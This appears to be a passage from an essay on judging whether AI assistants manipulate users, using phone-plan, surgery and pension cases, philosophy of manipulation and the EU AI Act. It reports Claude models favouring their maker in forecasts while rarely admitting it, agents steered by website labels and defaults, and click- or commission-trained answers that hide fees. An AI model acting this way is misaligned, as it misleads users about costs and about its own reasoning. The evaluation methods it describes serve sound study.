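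In a more realistic task, the user asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop and mentioned that they were thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its maker, Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate.

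The results can't be used to rank models. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tasks by testing Claude first, so they expect the comparison to be unfavourable to Claude. A model may also appear unbiased because it has no preference between the outcomes. Many of the biases were small, and for most of the commercial models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning.

To apply this method to phone plans, an evaluator could swap the names of the companies that sell A and B, keep all the terms the same, and repeat the request several hundred times in each version. If the recommendation follows the company's name, something other than the user's stated needs is affecting it. The cause might be a commission, a bias from training or a preference for a familiar brand, but the test wouldn't show which.

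### When a website steers the assistant

When an assistant searches for plans online, the defaults and labels on pages that other people designed may influence it. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, found that such features affected language models far more than they affected people. Weak cues that barely affected people changed the models' choices more, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

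In a 2025 preprint, Cherep and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, on a version of the basket game from Callaway's experiments, in which players lose points for uncovering information. They compared four nudges: marking a basket as the default, suggesting a basket, reducing the points lost for uncovering some information, and revealing the facts that were most useful according to a model of human choice. Each model played 300 to 340 games for each nudge and style of prompt.

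Without a default, GPT-4o earned about 163 points per game, about the same as people, and GPT-4o Mini earned 143. With a default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku each earned exactly 179.54, about 5 points more than people, which suggests that they accepted the default every time. This habit worked well because the researchers had picked a good default, but a website that picked its default for profit could also benefit from the habit.

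Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, didn't reliably solve the problem. According to the 2026 article, some newer reasoning models were about as sensitive as people in certain set-ups, but not consistently, and they needed much more computing power.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, studied the question in an online shop. Their software changes a web page before the agent reads it. In more than 80,000 trials, agents based on 17 models compared two similar products and put one in the basket. On some pages, the software added a line saying, for example, that the product was a best seller or an expert's top pick. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

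Among people, the added lines changed the chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. A lower price changed it by 9.4 points, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. The effects on agents were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points.

Part of this gap may reflect how consistent the agents are. An agent that always chooses the higher-rated of two similar products will show an effect of nearly 100 points, even if it gives ratings only slight weight. People choose less consistently, so the same preference looks weaker in them. Price and ratings are also good reasons to choose a product when the user hasn't said what they want. A choice that changes with the order in which the agent opened two pages is harder to defend.

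Consistency also means a website that can influence one user's assistant can probably influence everyone's. In the earlier example, sixty of the hundred users choose whichever plan comes first. If a "best seller" label on a comparison site raises the chance that the assistant puts B first from 50% to 90%, the expected number of users who choose B rises from 50 to 74, although none of them has seen the label.

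A developer can test for this by saving a copy of the comparison site, changing its order, defaults and labels, and sending the assistant the same request each time. The recommendation should stay the same as long as the contract terms are unchanged.

### Months of use, distrust and commercial pressure

None of these experiments followed people for months. Users might stop checking recommendations after receiving several good ones, or start reading contracts after paying an exit fee. In Sabour's emotional scenarios, participants seemed slightly more likely to move to a harmful option as the session went on, but that could be chance (p = 0.06). The five-step experiment can't measure such changes over months either, because participants learn before their contracts begin how the assistant influenced them. Delaying the disclosure for ten months would solve this, but some participants would then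 pay £75 as a result of the research.

The experiments also reveal little about people who have learned to distrust an assistant. Someone who has paid an exit fee because of bad advice might ignore even the reasoned answer. A small shift could therefore mean either that the assistant is fair or that its users no longer believe it, in which case they would miss good advice too. The most distrustful users may also be missing from a company's own records because they have left.

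Researchers can easily add a sentence about sponsors to a prompt, but real commercial incentives are harder to reproduce. A company that earns money from each sale could train its assistant on revenue, test thousands of answer layouts and keep the most profitable ones. It might also hold back for fear of bad publicity or regulators. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude used real conversations but didn't assign answers at random. A company that tests layouts on its own users has better evidence because it records which answers it tried, what users chose after each one, and which it kept.

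## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

An evaluator who applies the tests of reasoning, transparency and endorsement separately may get conflicting results for the same answer, and has to turn them into one decision. For example, a user can approve of a recommendation without ever learning how it influenced them, or lose money because of an influence even though a notice disclosed it.

The phone plan case is easier to judge than the next two because one plan is clearly better for the user. In the first, a health assistant tells a patient considering an operation that 90% of patients survive it, and doesn't mention the 10% who die. Its developer chose this wording because doctors think the operation is the best option for most such patients. In the second, a workplace assistant enrols a new employee in a pension and preselects a contribution of 3% of pay, which the employee can change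 at any time.

### Six cases and three tests

| Case | Reasoning | Transparency | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Preselected answer | Disputed | Passes if the assistant gives the real reason when asked | Plan passes, method disputed |
| Click-trained answer | Fails, unless manipulation requires intent | Fails, although the exit fee is one click away | Fails |
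| Commission answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Survival wording | Disputed | Disputed | May have no stable answer |
| Preselected savings rate | Disputed | Passes if the employee can easily learn why it is 3% | Passes for most employees, fails for some |

The preselected answer leads the user to the cheaper plan, A, but the same user would have accepted plan B if B had been ticked. Their reasoning therefore seems to have played no part in the choice, unless the tick was good evidence about the plan. If the developer always ticks whichever plan costs the user least, the tick is good evidence and trusting it is reasonable. If the developer ticked A for some other reason, the user was just lucky. An evaluator can test which is true by sending the same request from a user who will stay for two years. B is £72 cheaper for that user, so the tick should move to B. If it does, the preselected answer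 passes the reasoning test, but only just, because the user still can't check the recommendation.

The developer of the click-trained answer can say that nobody meant to hide the exit fee. If carelessness is enough for manipulation, as on Klenk's account, that defence gets weaker over time. A developer might not foresee at first that training on clicks would move exit fees behind a link, but it can't claim to be surprised after a few months of complaints. Intent still affects how much to blame the developer, but the user loses £75 either way, so the answer should fail.

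Nor does having the fee one click away make the answer transparent, since nothing in it prompts the user to look.

Patients told only the survival rate can work out the risk of death by subtraction, but the wording may still change what they decide. Hearing about survival may bring an overly frightened patient's fear closer to what a 10% risk warrants, while a calmer patient may not think about dying at all. The assistant gives both the same sentence, without information about how frightened they are. Both patients can see the number but probably won't realise that the choice of number is influencing them.

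Endorsement is even harder to establish here. A patient who agrees after hearing the survival rate might refuse after hearing the death rate, in which case their approval is weak evidence of what they want. Asking patients after the operation wouldn't help much, because only survivors could answer.

With the default savings rate, the disagreement is among employees rather than between the tests. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, automatic enrolment started many people saving but apparently held some others below the rate they would have picked. Most of the first group would probably endorse the default, and many of the second would not. The result of the reasoning test depends on what employees take the 3% rate to mean. Someone who reads it as the employer's advice has reasoned badly only if the employer never meant it as advice, and in that case the employer should have said so.

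### Ways to combine the tests

An evaluator could make transparency a necessary condition, so that any hidden influence fails. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum come close to this when they define manipulation as hidden influence. The click-trained and commission answers would fail under this rule. But the preselected answer would also fail if the assistant couldn't explain the tick, so an answer that saves the user £75 would be treated much the same as one that costs them £75. Transparency also can't be the only condition, because a commission answer labelled "Sponsored" would meet it and still hide the exit fee.

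Another option is to judge an influence by whether the user endorses it. Thaler and Sunstein's standard, "as judged by themselves", suggests this test. So does an argument by the philosopher Sarah Buss, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that an autonomous person would not always reject being manipulated, since people often value courtship that involves a good deal of it. The test gives the right result for the preselected answer, at least for users who don't mind the preselection. It gives the wrong result whenever the influence produced the endorsement, and it gives no result for a patient whose answer changes with the wording.

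In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the presumed will of the person subject to it. If an influence must meet both conditions to count as manipulative, the commission answer qualifies, because it creates a false belief about which plan is cheapest and leads the user away from what they asked for. The preselected answer meets neither condition. The survival wording isn't deceptive in any ordinary sense, so on this reading it would pass Goodin's test regardless of what the patient wants, which seems too quick a verdict when the decision could kill someone.

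The evaluator could instead weigh the results by what is at stake and whether the influencer has a conflict of interest. This has some support from Patricia Greenspan, who holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a particular relationship. A shopkeeper may praise the stock, but an adviser has a duty to the person asking and breaches it by taking a secret commission. Weighing the stakes also explains why a box ticked without explanation matters less on a phone contract than in a decision about surgery.

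The danger is that the developer, who usually does the weighing, will excuse small losses. Suppose plan B's seller pays the developer a £10 commission and the user loses £75, or £7.50 for every pound the developer earns. That loss may look trivial beside the value of a free assistant, but across a million such users it adds up to £75 million.

A better rule would combine a few fixed requirements with some weighing. An answer should fail if it buries a fact that would reverse the recommendation by the user's own criteria, or if an undisclosed payment affected the order of the options. Neither fault should be weighed against the answer's merits, because both are easy to avoid and the developer profits from a lenient judgement. For everything else, the assistant should ask for more of the user's attention when the stakes are higher.

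By this rule, the click-trained and commission answers fail and the reasoned answer passes. The preselected answer passes with a small fault. The survival wording needs correcting because the stakes are high and the death rate might change some patients' minds. The savings rate is acceptable as a starting point, but the assistant should do more to find out who wants a different one. An assistant that flattered its users or made them feel guilty would pass under this rule, so an evaluator would need to check for that separately. The rule also works only when the user has criteria, and not everyone does.

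### Whether manipulation that helps someone is still wrong

Even if an evaluator decides that the preselected answer is mildly manipulative, the user is still £75 better off, and it isn't obvious that anyone has done anything wrong.

Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Almost everyone would accept this, but there are two ways to explain why. Manipulation might be pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. Or it might be only prima facie wrong, meaning that we should presume it is wrong, but in some situations the presumption disappears and the manipulation doesn't count against the action. The difference matters if the interrogator could get the same information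 honestly. On the pro tanto view the interrogator ought to do so, while on the prima facie view the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer honesty.

Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two. In her view, the presumption against manipulation can disappear completely, as it plausibly does when someone misleads an opponent in a game or a play works on its audience's emotions. Otherwise, manipulation is still wrong to some degree, but a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong.

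Harm seems to make manipulation worse without being the only thing wrong with it. It is the simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, and it accounts well for the click-trained and commission answers, which both cost the user £75. But if harm were the whole explanation, nothing could be wrong with manipulating people for their own good, and showing that paternalistic nudges work would settle the long argument about them. Few philosophers, if any, defend that position.

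The other common explanation is that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. This can explain why manipulation is wrong even when it does no harm, but it has trouble explaining what is wrong with manipulation that makes people more autonomous. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy, yet it would still have been better to persuade her honestly. A defender can reply that the friend reduced her autonomy for a moment but increased it overall, which would explain why the manipulation seems to support her autonomy and still seems worse than honest persuasion.

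Buss objects that manipulation doesn't take away a person's autonomy, because they still make their own choice. This objection is weak in the commission case. The user does choose plan B, but they do so to save money, and the answer has made them less able to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a similar reply, that false beliefs reduce people's ability to achieve ends they have chosen for themselves.

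Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because manipulators use a person's own capacity to act on reasons for the manipulators' ends. He thinks this is true even of a benevolent manipulator, whose end is for the other person to get what they want. Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it just eases awkward social situations. His conclusion depends on counting a lot of harmless tact as manipulation, which an evaluator of assistants doesn't need to do.

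Sunstein gives a more painful example of kindness in his 2025 book on manipulation. When doctors found that his father had a brain tumour and about a year to live, his mother told his father that the tests had found nothing serious. Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong. She did know her husband, though, and a health assistant that softens bad news for thousands of patients has no comparable knowledge of any of them.

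Baron's position gives the most useful answer for the preselected plan. The unexplained tick wrongs the user very slightly, if at all, and a saving of £75 would easily outweigh that wrong if there were no other way to secure the saving. But the developer could get nearly all of the benefit by adding a sentence that explains why the plan is preselected, so the saving doesn't justify leaving that sentence out.

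### Judging the feature without settling the word

An evaluator can reach many of these verdicts without deciding what counts as manipulation. Barnhill advises judging the feature that provoked the complaint, which works for the other answers as well as the click-trained one. In the commission answer, that feature is the buried fee and the secret payment, and in the preselected answer it is a box ticked without a reason.

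Sophie Gibert goes further in a 2023 paper, arguing that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. An evaluator who followed her would ask which right each answer infringes. The commission answer plausibly infringes a right not to be misled about a price by someone offering advice. It is harder to name a right that the unexplained tick infringes, and on Gibert's view that would be a reason to stop worrying about it.

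The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gibert has to find such a right behind every clearly wrongful case, and that it has to be one we already have reason to believe in. Otherwise a critic could invent a "right to be told why a box is ticked" and the theory would explain nothing. Barnhill's advice doesn't require finding such a right, so it is safer to follow. The evaluator still has to decide what makes a feature objectionable, and the three tests are useful for that.

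### What the EU's AI Act would prohibit

Suppose all of these assistants are on sale in the European Union. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divides the article into four conditions, all of which must hold, and requires a plausible causal link between them. The guidelines aren't binding, and they call for reading the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

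All six cases meet the first condition, which is that someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

Next, the system has to deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. Misdirection fairly describes the click-trained answer. The developer's lack of intent is no defence in itself, because the guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone wanting them to, and list training on human feedback as one way this can happen. The developer could still argue that the behaviour was incidental, but it would have to show that it had taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

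The commission answer probably counts as deceptive, since the guidelines include misleading as well as false information. The preselected answer, the survival wording and the savings rate are less certain. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as typically designed to exploit cognitive biases. That description could cover all three, but only if they also undermine people's free choice.

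The third condition is that the technique materially distorts behaviour. It has to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting one's behaviour. Almost nobody who reads a one-line recommendation knows all that, so much depends on the word "appreciably", which the Commission takes to exclude minor influences.

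To interpret this condition, the European Commission turns to consumer law, under which even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the decision. Consumer law judges a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case involving the lender Compass Banca, that cognitive biases may still impair an average consumer's decisions. This may weaken a developer's argument that such a person would open the link and find the exit fee. Authorities can also consider particular individuals when an AI system tailors its influence to them. The law can therefore take people who skim into account, even though its standard is a more careful consumer.

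Most of the cases fail the fourth condition, that the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe the harm is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. A loss of £75 is probably too small. If a million users each lost £75, the number affected would count towards significance, but the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be significant.

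The preselected answer does no harm, so it is outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a similar example from the guidelines, in which a music service detects its listeners' moods and recommends matching songs while limiting how many depressing ones they hear.

The savings rate could do more damage than either bad phone-plan answer. Someone on £30,000 a year who would have saved 6% but stays at 3% puts aside £900 less each year, or £27,000 less over thirty years before any investment growth. Recital 29 of the Act, which explains this ban, includes harms that accumulate over time. But an employee on the same salary who would have saved nothing puts aside £27,000 more. A regulator would also have to show that a visible default, which anyone can change, appreciably impairs people's decisions.

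An operation that a patient would have refused could do significant harm. The recital exempts lawful medical practices that follow medical standards such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. But many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines consent, so if the survival wording manipulated the patient, the consent that was supposed to excuse it may not be valid.

A health assistant also has other rules to follow. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reaching the last mile* that software that informs treatment decisions generally belongs at least in Class IIa under the EU's medical device rules, and that AI in that class automatically counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Whether those rules apply can depend on small design choices, such as whether a chatbot gives general information or advice about one patient.

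The EU AI Act judges influence mainly by its effect on people's reasoning and the harm it causes, and less by whether it is disclosed. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but involves explaining the system's objectives and how it works. A notice isn't always enough, because a recital to the Act also covers techniques that people know about but can't resist. The Act gives little weight to whether people would endorse the influence, except when they consent to medical treatment.

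An answer that falls outside the ban can still be unlawful. According to the recital, unfair commercial practices that cause consumers economic harm are always prohibited, with or without AI. Consumer law fits the click-trained and commission answers better than Article 5(1)(a) does, because its test is whether a practice is likely to change what an average consumer buys. The Future of Privacy Forum also points to the Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

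### Sunstein's proposed right and developers' own rules

In the same 2025 book, Sunstein applies his proposed legal right against manipulation to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and sludge.

Several of Sunstein's introductory examples resemble the commission answer about phone plans, which puts a monthly price in the heading and keeps a £105 fee out of sight. A property company gets tenants to focus on the monthly rent and not on the very high costs of electricity, water and repairs. A hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. An airline ticket costs "just $199" until extra fees bring it to $299, which Sunstein calls deception without lying.

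He defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, so the answer produced by training on clicks would not count as deception. The AI Act, by contrast, does not require human intent. A right that covered only deliberate influence would give a company some reason to let training find its sales techniques and to avoid looking closely at them. To prevent this, the right would have to cover carelessness too.

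Sunstein's list also includes a case closer to the savings rate, in which a city makes clean energy the default and lets customers opt out to save money. He thinks we should define manipulation before judging it, and that a manipulative act might be good even if such acts are presumptively wrong. A right against every manipulative default would therefore prohibit more than his view requires.

Companies also write rules for their own models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A general rule against manipulating people would leave open the cases where people disagree about what counts as manipulation, including the preselected answer. A narrower rule is easier to check. For example, OpenAI's promise that advertising won't influence ChatGPT's answers would forbid the commission answer, and an auditor could test this by removing the payment and repeating the request. The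 click-trained answer would comply with that promise because nobody paid for it, but it would cost users just as much. To cover both, a developer could also require the first line of an answer to state the cost that matters most to the user.

### The smallest repair for each case

| Case | Smallest repair | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected answer | Add "Plan A has no exit fee, so it costs you £75 less than B" | About four seconds |
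| Click-trained answer | Rank plans by total cost until the move, and put that total in the heading | Almost none |
| Commission answer | The same, and stop the commission from affecting the order | Almost none |
| Survival wording | Say "Out of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die" | About a second |
| Preselected savings rate | Say that 3% is only a starting point, and ask whether the employee wants to save more | Perhaps half a minute, once |

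These times assume that people read about four words a second. If the move abroad has fallen through, the sentence for the preselected answer gives the user a chance to notice that the recommendation no longer fits, and that B would now save them £72 over two years. If an hour of the user's time is worth £15, the four seconds spent reading the sentence are worth less than 2p. The average saving per user would exceed that even if only one user in about 4,300 caught the mistake.

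This calculation slightly overstates the value of explanations. A user who reads one line won't read ten sentences just because each takes four seconds, and an assistant that explains everything may bury the exit fee again. The developer has to pick the fact that most affects the choice and leave the others for users who ask.

The click-trained answer can be fixed without extra words. The heading "£15 a month" can become "£255 over ten months", and A, at £180, can move above it. Adding the total without changing the order wouldn't be enough, because a user who reads only the first line would see £255 and nothing to compare it with. The developer also has to stop rewarding clicks alone in training, or the next version of the assistant may go back to the old heading.

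The developer of the commission answer can still accept commissions, provided they play no part in the ranking.

Giving both figures for the operation doesn't remove the framing completely, because one of them still comes first, but it does show the risk of death to patients who might not have thought about it. Because the stakes are high, the assistant could reasonably take more than a second of the patient's attention, for instance by asking what worries them most before it describes the operation, though a question like that would be a nuisance to someone choosing a phone contract.

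The savings assistant should keep 3% as the default for employees who don't answer its question. Forcing everyone to choose a rate before enrolling would help those who want to save more, but some people who now save only because of the default might put the form aside and save nothing.
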